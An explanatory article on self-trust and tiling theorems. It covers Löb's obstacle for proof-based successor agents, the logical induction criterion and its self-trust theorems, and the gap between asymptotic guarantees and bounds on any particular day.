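# Asymptotic and finite-time guarantees in self-trust and tiling theorems

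## Successor agents, Löb's theorem and logical induction

Self-trust and tiling theorems are mathematical results about agents that are succeeded by later or rewritten versions of themselves. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and is usually a computer program. The *predecessor* is the agent that decides now, and the *successor* is the later or rewritten agent whose choices the predecessor must evaluate. A design *tiles* if an agent of that design has no motive to replace it with another. An agent has *self-trust* if, in forming its present expectations, it defers to those its later self will have. The subject draws on mathematical logic, probability and decision theory. It took shape in 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote a paper on tiling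 agents and an obstacle to them that comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Most of the theorems proved since then for reasoners with limited computing time are asymptotic, meaning that they hold in the limit as time goes to infinity but don't establish what happens at any particular finite time.

The problem arises even for an agent that never modifies its own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that such an agent's future self is part of its environment. Building a successor that shares your goals is then much the same task as keeping your own goals stable over time. This is easier for a textbook Bayesian reasoner, because its later beliefs are its earlier ones updated on evidence, but it must start out large enough to model every way the world might be. Agents too small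 for that revise their beliefs by other rules, which can make their later plans conflict with their earlier ones.

### A choice between today and day f(n)

An agent on day *n* can either commit to an action now or leave the choice to its future self on day *f(n)*. Either way, the result has a utility between 0 and 1. The function *f* is a *deferral function*, which means that *f(n)* is later than *n* and can be computed in time at most polynomial in *f(n)*. For example, if *f* doubles its input, the agent of day 1,000 can defer to the agent of day 2,000.

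Suppose the action is to name the parity, odd or even, of a digit of π so far out that its calculation finishes between day *n* and day 2*n*. A correct answer pays 1 on day *n* and 0.9 on day 2*n*, and a wrong answer pays nothing. If the predecessor answers on day *n*, it has to guess, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If it waits, the payoff is 0.9 if the successor finishes the calculation and gives the result, but the expected payoff is only 0.45 if the successor guesses. So the predecessor should wait only if it gives the successor a probability above 5/9, about 0.56, of answering correctly.

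The predecessor has to arrive at that probability without knowing which parity the successor will name. If it knew, it would know the digit and could collect the full payoff today. An agent cannot predict the particular actions of a successor cleverer than itself, so any trust it has must rest on something more abstract. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), uses the principle to test formal models and argues that expected utility maximization, the usual model of rational choice, fails the test. *Embedded Agency* attributes this failure to Bayesian decision theory's assumption of logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of what one already believes. For such a reasoner, "my successor will act rationally" means the same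 as "my successor will follow this one policy, which I can already write down". In the example, a logically omniscient predecessor knows the digit and answers at once. Real planners are more like a driver who works out a route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to his future self.

### Löb's theorem and the agent that acts on proofs

Formal proof can model abstract trust, because a proof can cover every action a program might take without listing them. Let *T* be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose the successor names a parity only after it finds a proof in *T* that the digit has that parity. The predecessor also works in *T*, and it defers only if it can prove there that any parity the successor names will be correct.

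The predecessor can show that if the successor says "odd", then *T* proves that the digit is odd, and likewise for "even". To conclude that the successor's answer is correct, the predecessor must also prove in *T* that if *T* proves the digit is odd, then it is odd, and the same for "even". Löb showed in 1955 that a theory like *T* can prove such an implication only when it already proves the statement in question, here that the digit is odd or that it is even.

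Let □φ denote the sentence "*T* proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ. So *T* cannot prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" unless it can already prove φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a twelve-line derivation. A slightly shorter version follows, and *T* proves each line.

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The sentence ψ amounts to "if *T* proves this very sentence, then φ". Gödel's method of self-reference supplies such a ψ for any φ.
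3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2, because provability carries across implications.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), for the same reason.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, because *T* can verify that its own proofs are proofs.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 1.
8. ψ, from lines 7 and 2.
9. □ψ, since *T* has now proved ψ and can check that it has.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

Apply this to the digit. For general approval of the successor, the predecessor needs □φ → φ twice, once with φ as "the digit is odd" and once with φ as "the digit is even". By Löb's theorem *T* would then prove both that the digit is odd and that it is even, and *T* would be inconsistent. A consistent *T* proves the step for the true parity only, and the predecessor cannot tell which one that is until it has computed the digit. It could still approve the successor by running the whole calculation in advance, but then it has done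 the successor's work, and there was no point in waiting. This is the *Löbian obstacle*: a consistent theory cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that acts on proofs cannot vouch in this way for a successor that uses the same theory. (An agent searches only for proofs up to some length, and there are bounded versions of Löb's theorem for that case.)

Adding the missing assumption to *T* by hand does not help, because the enlarged theory would still have to prove its own soundness, and a theory that does so for every sentence is inconsistent. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a short proof. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "the theory does not prove γ". If the theory proves its own soundness, then it proves that □γ implies γ. By the choice of γ, it also proves that □γ implies the negation of γ. It therefore proves that □γ is false,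 which is equivalent to γ. So it proves γ, and hence also □γ, which is a contradiction. A predecessor can avoid this problem by working in a stronger theory than its successor's, since a stronger theory may well prove the weaker one sound. But each agent in the line then reasons in a weaker theory than the one before, which is undesirable for self-improvement.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, traces the problem to the requirement that the predecessor accept whatever the successor concludes. A predecessor can accept one particular judgement by looking at its proof, but to delegate, it must affirm in advance that any judgement the successor might reach is correct. Weaver noted that the predecessor could avoid this by forbidding the successor to act and using it as a theorem-proving assistant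 whose proofs the predecessor checks. This works as long as the predecessor is still there to check them, but in the example it is gone by day 2*n*, when the successor has to name the parity.

Ahrenbach argues that Löb's theorem is a problem for agents that merely have beliefs, and not only for formal arithmetic. The proof uses a self-referential sentence and three rules: the box carries across implications, what holds under one box holds under two, and a box can be put in front of any theorem. If the box is read as "the agent believes", the most common logic of belief satisfies all of these once the agent can form self-referential sentences. That logic also contains the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent does believe one. The argument assumes that belief is all or nothing and that the agent believes every logical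 consequence of its beliefs, so an agent that lacks either property may avoid this result.

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their formal model, one naive design reasons incorrectly and puts off an important task forever, which they call the *procrastination paradox*. In the example, suppose that a late answer were worth as much as an early one. The agent of day 1,000 could leave the question to day 2,000 because it expects its successor to handle it, the agent of day 2,000 could leave it to day 4,000 for the same reason, and nobody would ever name a parity. An account of self-trust therefore has to give the predecessor a reason to rely on its successor other than a proof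 of its own soundness.

Researchers still treat the Löbian obstacle as a constraint. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI systems, lists it among the formal barriers to certifying a successor, and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a bounded period. The proposal to move from proof to probability is about as old as the obstacle. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents tile. Proving trust, rather than only avoiding the impossibility proof, first requires a theory of what probabilities to assign to unfinished calculations.

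### Probabilities for calculations nobody has finished

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to find it in a reasonable time, but most people would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each of the ten possible values. The definition of π determines the digit, so the uncertainty comes entirely from not having computed it. This is called *logical uncertainty*, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about, say, a coin that has landed out of sight, which no amount of thinking would resolve.

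Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A predecessor that fully obeyed these laws could never assign probability 0.5 to "the digit is odd", and would have no use for a successor that had thought for longer.

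*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced full coherence with a weaker requirement and showed that a computable procedure can meet it. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market.

On every day *n*, each sentence φ of a formal language has a *price* P<sub>n</sub>(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a 75% degree of belief. A *market* is a computable sequence of daily price lists. A *deductive process* is a growing list of sentences that some slow and reliable source has established. A standard choice is to let D<sub>n</sub>, the list on day *n*, contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. A *plausible world* on day *n* is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything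 in D<sub>n</sub> true. It need not be consistent in any deeper way, since nobody could check that on day *n*. A *trader* is a strategy that decides how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including today's. Only *efficiently computable* traders matter, meaning those whose strategy for day *n* can be written down in time polynomial in *n*.

This example of a small market uses prices from Garrabrant and colleagues. Let φ and ψ be two sentences such that "φ or ψ" is provable in arithmetic but neither sentence is provable alone. The price of φ is 20 cents and the price of ψ is 30 cents. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5. The value of the holding, minus the $5, depends on the world.

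| World | Net worth of the trader | Plausible once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ"? |
|---|---|---|
| neither sentence true | −$5 | no |
| only φ true | +$5 | yes |
| only ψ true | +$5 | yes |
| both true | +$15 | yes |

Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever appear on the list. The prices were wrong because the pair of shares cost 50 cents and at least one of them must pay a dollar. One such purchase does the market little harm, but a trader that could repeat it every day at those prices would make unlimited gains.

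Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its worst plausible loss is $4.50, and its gains grow without bound. A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

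One technical condition in the definition that matters for self-trust is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above would profit at every possible price, so it could exploit any market. If the trader's orders have to vary continuously, there is some price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and the market can settle there. Questions about a logical inductor's own prices must therefore have slightly blurred thresholds, such as "about 50 cents or more" instead of "exactly 50 cents or more".

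The existence proof uses the same fact. Garrabrant and colleagues enumerate the efficiently computable traders, combine them into one large trader that includes more of them every day, and each day look for prices at which the combined trader has no profitable trade. The procedure is computable but extremely slow, and it works for every deductive process. From the logical induction criterion alone, they derive many properties, including several that express the inductor's trust in its own future beliefs.

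### What holds eventually and what holds on day 1,000

Nearly all of those properties use the symbol ≈<sub>n</sub>. For two sequences of numbers, x<sub>n</sub> ≈<sub>n</sub> y<sub>n</sub> means that x<sub>n</sub> − y<sub>n</sub> tends to zero as *n* grows, so for every ε > 0 there is a day *N* after which x<sub>n</sub> and y<sub>n</sub> always differ by less than ε. This statement is *asymptotic* because it guarantees that *N* exists for each ε but puts no limit on its size. A *finite-time* statement either names a day and an error bound ("by day 1,000 the error is below 0.01") or gives a formula for computing *N* from any ε.

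Errors that tend to zero can do so at very different rates. An error of 1/*n* is 0.001 on day 1,000 and has been below 0.01 since day 101. An error of 1/ln *n* is still about 0.14 on day 1,000 and does not fall below 0.01 until roughly day 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>. An error that equals 1 for the first trillion days and 0 from then on also tends to zero. Theorems about logical inductors usually begin with another quantifier, "for every efficiently computable sequence of questions", so *N*, the day after which the error stays below ε, may depend on the sequence as well as on ε.

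The gap between asymptotic and finite-time guarantees comes from the criterion itself, as the proof that prices converge shows. Suppose the price of some φ fell below 45 cents and rose above 55 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 10 cents per round. Over infinitely many rounds, it would exploit the market. A logical inductor cannot be exploited, so the number of rounds must be finite. It could still be a million, which would earn the trader at least $100,000, because the criterion rules out unlimited profits but sets no bound on finite ones.

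Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors are closed under finite perturbations. For example, if a logical inductor's prices for the first million days are replaced with any other computable prices, the result is still a logical inductor. The criterion alone therefore implies nothing about the prices on day 1,000 except that they lie between 0 and 1. Any stronger guarantee about a particular day depends on the particular algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the properties of their own algorithm hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit", and they call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

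An agent that must decide today needs a bound on today's error, which an asymptotic guarantee does not provide. In the earlier example of the digit of π, suppose today is day 1,000 and the predecessor's price for "the successor will name the right parity" is 0.60. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, against 0.50 for guessing now, so the predecessor should wait if the price is sound. Let the error be the gap between this price and the share of such cases in which the successor is right. If a theorem guarantees that the error is below 0.01 by day 1,000, the share is at least 0.59 and waiting is worth at least 0.53, so the predecessor should wait. Any guaranteed error below 0.044 would be enough, because waiting breaks even at a share of 5/9, or about 0.556. If the theorem guarantees only that the error tends to zero, the share could be 0.50 today, and waiting would be worth 0.45, less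 than guessing now.

The same arithmetic works for any pair of options. If the predecessor knows the value of acting now, and its estimate for waiting is off by at most *e*, it can rely on the comparison whenever the two values differ by more than *e*. If both estimates may be off by *e*, the difference must be more than 2*e*. The predecessor can't apply either rule without a number for *e* on the day it decides, however small *e* eventually becomes. An asymptotic theorem is more useful to an agent that repeats the choice every day forever, because the theorem covers all but finitely many of its decisions for any fixed positive error. A predecessor that faces the choice once, on day 1,000, does not know whether day 1,000 is among the exceptions.

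## What the self-trust theorems of logical induction say

To compare guessing on day 1,000 with waiting until day 2,000, the predecessor needs an expected value for a payoff that depends on an unfinished calculation, and some relation between its present prices and its prices on day 2,000. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value and prove four theorems about the relation. The theorems hold for every logical inductor whose underlying theory can represent computable functions, as Peano arithmetic can.

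### Expected values of unfinished calculations

A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula that provably defines exactly one number. "The successor's payoff on day 2,000" is an example if the successor is a program. All the variables here lie between 0 and 1.

On day *n*, the inductor's expectation of such a variable X is the average of *n* prices:

E<sub>n</sub>(X) = (1/*n*) · [P<sub>n</sub>("X > 0") + P<sub>n</sub>("X > 1/*n*") + … + P<sub>n</sub>("X > (*n*−1)/*n*")]

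Let X be 0.9 if the successor names the right parity and 0 if it doesn't. On day 10 the formula uses ten sentences. The nine from "X > 0" to "X > 0.8" are true exactly if the successor is right, and "X > 0.9" is false either way. If the inductor prices the nine at 0.60 each and the last at 0, the expectation is 9 × 0.60 / 10 = 0.54, which is the value of waiting at that price. On day 1,000 the formula uses a thousand sentences with thresholds 0.001 apart, so the rounding error is at most 0.001.

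The more obvious formula would multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid it because an inductor that has not yet worked out that X has only one value might give high probability to several values at once, and the sum could then exceed 1. But the inductor may still give the nine equivalent sentences different probabilities on day 10. In the limit, it learns to give them the same probability, and it learns that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

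### Four theorems about later prices

A computable market is a program, so its future prices are unfinished calculations too. The formula "P<sub>2000</sub>(φ)" defines the price that the program will output for φ on day 2,000. Writing the formula down takes almost no time, but evaluating it requires running the market up to day 2,000. The theorems put quotation marks around descriptions that the inductor reasons about, to distinguish them from numbers it already has.

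Let *f* be a deferral function and let X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, … be an efficiently computable sequence of variables. This means that the inductor can write down the question for day *n* quickly, however long the answer takes. The theorem called *expected future expectations* is

E<sub>n</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) ≈<sub>n</sub> E<sub>n</sub>("E<sub>f(n)</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>)").

On the left is today's expectation of X<sub>n</sub>. On the right is today's expectation of what the expectation will be on day *f(n)*. The version for sentences is called *no expected net update*:

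P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈<sub>n</sub> E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)").

In the example, φ<sub>n</sub> is "the digit in question on day *n* is odd". If the price of φ<sub>1000</sub> on day 1,000 is 0.50 and the error has become small by then, the predecessor cannot expect the sentence's price on day 2,000 to be 0.70 on average. It can still expect the price to move a long way, for instance to 0 or to 1 with equal probability.

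These two theorems do not give the predecessor a reason to wait. A market that priced every sentence at 0.50 forever, and was certain it would do so, would satisfy *no expected net update* exactly, but thinking for longer would never make its beliefs more accurate. (Traders could exploit such a market, so it would not be a logical inductor.) One aim Garrabrant and colleagues set for their theory is that a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This requires a link between what the successor believes and what is true.

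The theorem *no expected net update under conditionals* supplies one. It multiplies both sides by a weight w<sub>f(n)</sub> between 0 and 1:

E<sub>n</sub>("X<sub>n</sub> · w<sub>f(n)</sub>") ≈<sub>n</sub> E<sub>n</sub>("E<sub>f(n)</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>) · w<sub>f(n)</sub>").

The weight can depend on any prices up to and including those of day *f(n)*, as long as it varies continuously with them and has an efficiently computable formula. It selects the cases the theorem covers. For example, a weight that is 1 when the successor will value X<sub>n</sub> above 0.7 and 0 otherwise limits the theorem to cases in which the successor's value will be above 0.7.

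In the digit example, let *q* be the price of "the digit is odd" on day 2,000. The successor names "odd" if *q* is above 0.5 and "even" otherwise, except that just above 0.5 it randomizes, so that its probability *w* of naming "odd" varies continuously with *q*. It is right if it names "odd" and the digit is odd, or names "even" and the digit is even. With *w* as the weight, the theorem lets the predecessor replace the unknown truth value with *q* in both cases. The predecessor's probability of a right answer is then the expected value of *q·w* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*), up to an error that tends to zero. That expected value is the price the predecessor expects the successor to put on its own answer.

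Suppose the predecessor gives probability 0.2 to the calculation finishing in time. If it finishes, *q* will be close to 0 or 1, and otherwise *q* will stay near 0.5. The successor's chance of being right is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and waiting is worth 0.54. The predecessor gets this figure just by predicting how confident the successor will be, without any opinion on which parity the successor will name, as the Vingean principle requires.

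### Self-trust and the blurred threshold

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *self-trust* is the special case in which the weight marks a later price above some level p<sub>n</sub>:

E<sub>n</sub>("1(φ<sub>n</sub>) · Ind<sub>δ<sub>n</sub></sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > p<sub>n</sub>)") ≳<sub>n</sub> p<sub>n</sub> · E<sub>n</sub>("Ind<sub>δ<sub>n</sub></sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) > p<sub>n</sub>)").

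Here 1(φ) is the variable that equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳<sub>n</sub> means that the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that tends to zero. Ind<sub>δ</sub>(*x* > *y*) is the *continuous threshold indicator*, which is 0 when *x* is at most *y*, rises linearly to 1 as *x* goes from *y* to *y* + δ, and stays at 1 above that. For example, if *y* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the indicator is 0 for a later price *x* of 0.94, 0.3 for 0.953, and 1 for 0.97.

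Dividing both sides by the expected value of the indicator gives, roughly, that conditional on later thinking φ more than 95% likely, the inductor now thinks φ at least 95% likely. This holds even if it currently gives φ a low probability. But the division also enlarges the error. If the inequality is off by 0.01 on some day, and the predecessor gives probability 0.02 to its successor being so confident, the guaranteed conditional probability is 0.95 − 0.01/0.02 = 0.45. The less likely the predecessor thinks such confidence is, the smaller the error must be to give the same guarantee. If the indicator's expected value tends to zero, the theorem puts no constraint on the conditional probability.

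The threshold has to be continuous because the theorem is false with a sharp cutoff. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day *f(n)* is below 0.5. If that price is 0.5 or more, φ<sub>n</sub> is false by construction, and the inductor learns to give almost no probability to φ<sub>n</sub> being true in that case. So the claim "given a later price of at least 0.5, the probability is at least 0.5" fails, and the predecessor is right not to defer. The predecessor can defer when the threshold is continuous. On day *f(n)* the price of φ<sub>n</sub> will be so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. With a level of 0.49 and δ = 0.005, the indicator is then 1, and the predecessor's probability for φ<sub>n</sub> is about 0.5, which is above 0.49.

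### The trade behind the theorems

If a market kept violating *no expected net update* by more than some fixed amount, a trader could profit from it indefinitely. With *f(n)* = 2*n*, for example, the violation would be 10 cents if φ cost 50 cents on day 1,000 while the market expected its price on day 2,000 to be 60 cents.

To trade on this, the trader needs an asset that pays the future price. It can build one by buying a thousandth of a share in each of the thousand sentences "P<sub>2000</sub>(φ) > *i*/1000", for *i* from 0 to 999. This bundle (the "note") pays the day-2,000 price of φ in dollars, to within a tenth of a cent. By the definition of expectation, it costs E<sub>1000</sub>("P<sub>2000</sub>(φ)") on day 1,000, which is 60 cents.

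On day 1,000 the trader buys one share of φ for 50 cents and sells one note for 60 cents. On day 2,000 the trader sells its share at that day's price, *q*, and buys the note back for about *q*. The note costs about *q* because its payoff by then depends only on that day's prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove separately that an inductor's expectation of its own current price approaches that price.

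| Price of φ on day 2,000 | Cash from day 1,000 | Sale of φ | Purchase of the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.98 | +0.10 | +0.98 | −0.98 | +0.10 |

The trader makes ten cents however the price moves, without needing to learn whether φ is true. Between the two days its worst plausible loss is 90 cents, in a world where φ is false and the note pays a full dollar. Its risk stays bounded if it opens each new round only after closing the last. If the note is cheaper than φ, the trader takes the opposite positions. If ten-cent gaps appeared infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market, which the logical induction criterion rules out. The same argument applies to any fixed gap size, so only finitely many days can have a gap that large.

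The real trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying nothing to buying a full share when the gap reaches ten cents. It could buy nothing at a gap of ten cents, half a share at ten and a half, and a full share at eleven or more.

The trader also has to know, on day 2,000, that the trade from day 1,000 is due. On day *m* it runs *f* on every earlier day for a number of steps polynomial in *m* and checks whether the output is *m*. It never misses a due date, because the definition of a deferral function requires that *f(n)* be computable in time polynomial in *f(n)*. The function can grow as fast as 2<sup>n</sup> or much faster, but its running time must be polynomial in its output. A function that returns *n* + 1 or *n* + 2 depending on the parity of some extremely remote digit of π would not qualify, assuming that there is no shortcut for computing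 the digit.

In the appendix, Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorems without building this trader for each one. They first show that on day *f(n)* the inductor's price for φ<sub>n</sub> agrees with its expectation of that price. They then use a general result, *preemptive learning*, to bring the agreement forward to day *n*. Roughly, if the price of every late sentence in an efficiently computable sequence will at some point rise to at least *p*, then the price of the *n*-th sentence is already close to *p* or higher on day *n*, once *n* is large enough. Essentially the same proof works for the theorems with weights, because the weight is a known number on day *f(n)* and both sides can be multiplied by it.

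### What the date N may depend on

Written out in full, *no expected net update* has these quantifiers, in this order:

1. for every consistent, computably axiomatized theory that can represent computable functions, and every computable logical inductor over it,
2. for every deferral function *f*,
3. for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, …,
4. for every ε > 0,
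5. there is a date *N* such that
6. for every day *n* after *N*, P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) and E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)") differ by less than ε.

*N* may depend on the inductor, the function, the sequence and ε, since it is chosen after them. In *no expected net update under conditionals* it may also depend on the sequence of weights, and in *self-trust* on the sequences p<sub>n</sub> and δ<sub>n</sub>.

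Because logical inductors are closed under finite perturbations, a suitable choice of inductor can push *N* past any date.

*N* also depends on the sequence, which is easier to overlook. Changing finitely many members of an efficiently computable sequence leaves it efficiently computable. Suppose that on day 1,000 the inductor's price for some sentence is 0.1 away from its expectation of the later price. Then some efficiently computable sequence has that sentence in position 1,000, and for this sequence and ε = 0.1, *N* cannot be earlier than day 1,000. The predecessor's question about the digit belongs to infinitely many sequences, each with its own *N*, and the theorem does not single out one of them. For a sequence that repeats a single sentence every day, the theorem has very little content, because the price of a fixed sentence converges anyway and both sides approach the same limit.

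A longer deferral ties up a trader's money for longer. If *f* doubles its input, the one-round-at-a-time trader above starts on day 1,000 and completes its tenth round on day 1,024,000 at the earliest, with a profit of one dollar. With *f(n)* = 2<sup>n</sup>, its first round ends on a day whose number has 302 digits. Other traders may spread their money better, and the explicit algorithm caps what any of them can earn. But slower settlement puts less pressure on the market to close a gap early.

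Garrabrant and colleagues say in many of these results that the inductor learns something "in a timely manner". An inductor assigns the numbers p<sub>n</sub> to the sentences φ<sub>n</sub> in a timely manner if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈<sub>n</sub> p<sub>n</sub>, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is an N after which the two always differ by less than ε. They add that "there are no requirements on how large N gets as a function of ε". "Timely" is relative to the deductive process. Suppose that the *n*-th sentence of some efficiently computable sequence is a theorem whose proof takes 10<sup>n</sup> days to appear. For all but finitely many *n*, the inductor gives that sentence a high price on day *n*, long before the proof appears.

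Checking the *n*-th sentence on the *n*-th day is a convention. If a sequence is efficiently computable, so is the sequence of every second member, or of the members in positions 1, 4, 9 and so on. The inductor therefore also learns to assign correct probabilities to two new sentences a day, or to any number that grows polynomially. Each change of pace gives a different sequence, and so possibly a different *N*.

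### Exact equality for the ideal Bayesian

For a reasoner with coherent probabilities that updates by conditioning on what it observes, the counterpart of *no expected net update* is an exact equation. It is the law of total probability, so it holds on every day, with no *N* and no ε. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a murder case. A detective will learn tomorrow whether a certain letter exists. If it does, the probability that Miss Scarlet is guilty will be 0.8, and if it does not, 0.3. If the detective thinks the two cases are equally likely, the probability of guilt today has to be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, which is also the expected value of tomorrow's probability.

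Philosophers call a principle of this kind *Reflection*. Bas van Fraassen's version requires that an agent's probability for A, given that its later probability for A will be *r*, should be *r*. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the betting argument for it, which closely resembles the trade above. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.25 to having a later probability of 0.6 for A, and that given this, its present probability for A is 0.5. With three bets at a stake of one dollar, a bookmaker can then guarantee a profit of 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2.5 cents. So one violation on one day is enough for a sure loss. The ideal Bayesian's guarantee is exact because its standard forbids even one sure loss, whereas a logical inductor can have finitely many losses of this kind, of any size, and still meet its criterion.

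Briggs argues, however, that rationality doesn't require unqualified Reflection. In an example by David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, you should already be 99% sure that you can fly. The qualified principle that Briggs defends applies only to an agent who is certain that it will condition on true evidence. This principle follows from the axioms of probability if the agent knows its own present probabilities, the propositions it might learn exclude each other and cover all cases, and the agent is certain that conditioning is the right way to update.

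The theorems about logical inductors contain a similar proviso in their notation. The formula "P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ)" stands for the output of the inductor's own program on day *f(n)*, not for whatever some machine will display on that day. If somebody rewrites the successor's code or corrupts its memory in the meantime, the theorems do not apply to its prices, and the predecessor needs some other reason to rely on them.

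### Trust in limiting prices

A deferral function always outputs a finite day. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether an inductor could also trust P<sub>∞</sub>(φ), the limit of the price of φ as time goes to infinity. He wanted a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic such that, for every sentence φ, E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>∞</sub>(φ)") is asymptotically equal to P<sub>n</sub>(φ), and Peano arithmetic proves that P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.

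The trade above does not help here, because a trader could not settle a note that pays the limiting price on any day. The limiting price also may not be computable. Its existence is a problem too, because the proof that prices converge assumes that the underlying theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Garrabrant gives an example that meets the first condition and fails the second. It adds a rule to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever turns up a contradiction. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the rule never takes effect. But the rule lets Peano arithmetic prove that the limit exists, because either the theory is consistent and the usual proof works, or it is inconsistent and the limit is 0. Let ⊤ be a trivially true sentence, so that its price tends to 1. Peano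 arithmetic proves that P<sub>∞</sub>(⊤) is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so the expectation of P<sub>∞</sub>(⊤) tends to the inductor's limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That probability is below 1, because Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency and a logical inductor gives limiting probability 1 only to sentences that its theory proves. The difference between the price of ⊤ and the expectation of P<sub>∞</sub>(⊤) therefore does not tend to 0.

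Garrabrant and colleagues show, however, that for any computable function *g*, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day *n* that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in *g(n)* symbols or fewer, again only for large enough *n*. It can therefore come to trust that arithmetic is consistent up to any computable proof length without becoming certain that it is consistent at every length.

One commenter on the post proposed a construction that follows a suggestion of Garrabrant's. If a contradiction turns up, the deductive process continues by adding sentences consistent with those it already has, so that Peano arithmetic can prove that the process always leads to some consistent theory. The commenter later marked one step as false and concluded that the construction was probably broken. That step infers from the convergence of prices that, for some particular finite set of days, Peano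 arithmetic can prove that the price is within ε of its limit on all other days. The error is probably again in the order of the quantifiers, because a theory can prove that such a set exists without proving that any particular set works.

The same commenter then proposed a weaker statement, conditional on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, or Con(PA). For any deferral function *f*,

E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ)" | Con(PA)) ≈<sub>n</sub> P<sub>n</sub>(φ).

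In words, supposing that arithmetic is consistent should not change what the inductor expects its own later price to be. The commenter's reason was that Con(PA) is true, so conditioning on it should only improve the estimate, and if it did, an efficient trader could profit. The proof sketch replaces the price on day *f(n)* with the limiting price, and the limiting price with today's price, all conditional on Con(PA). Its justification is that Peano arithmetic together with Con(PA) proves that the prices form a logical inductor. Both replacements rely on trust in the limiting price conditional on Con(PA), and the sketch asserts this trust without deriving it. Nobody in the thread replied or checked the sketch.

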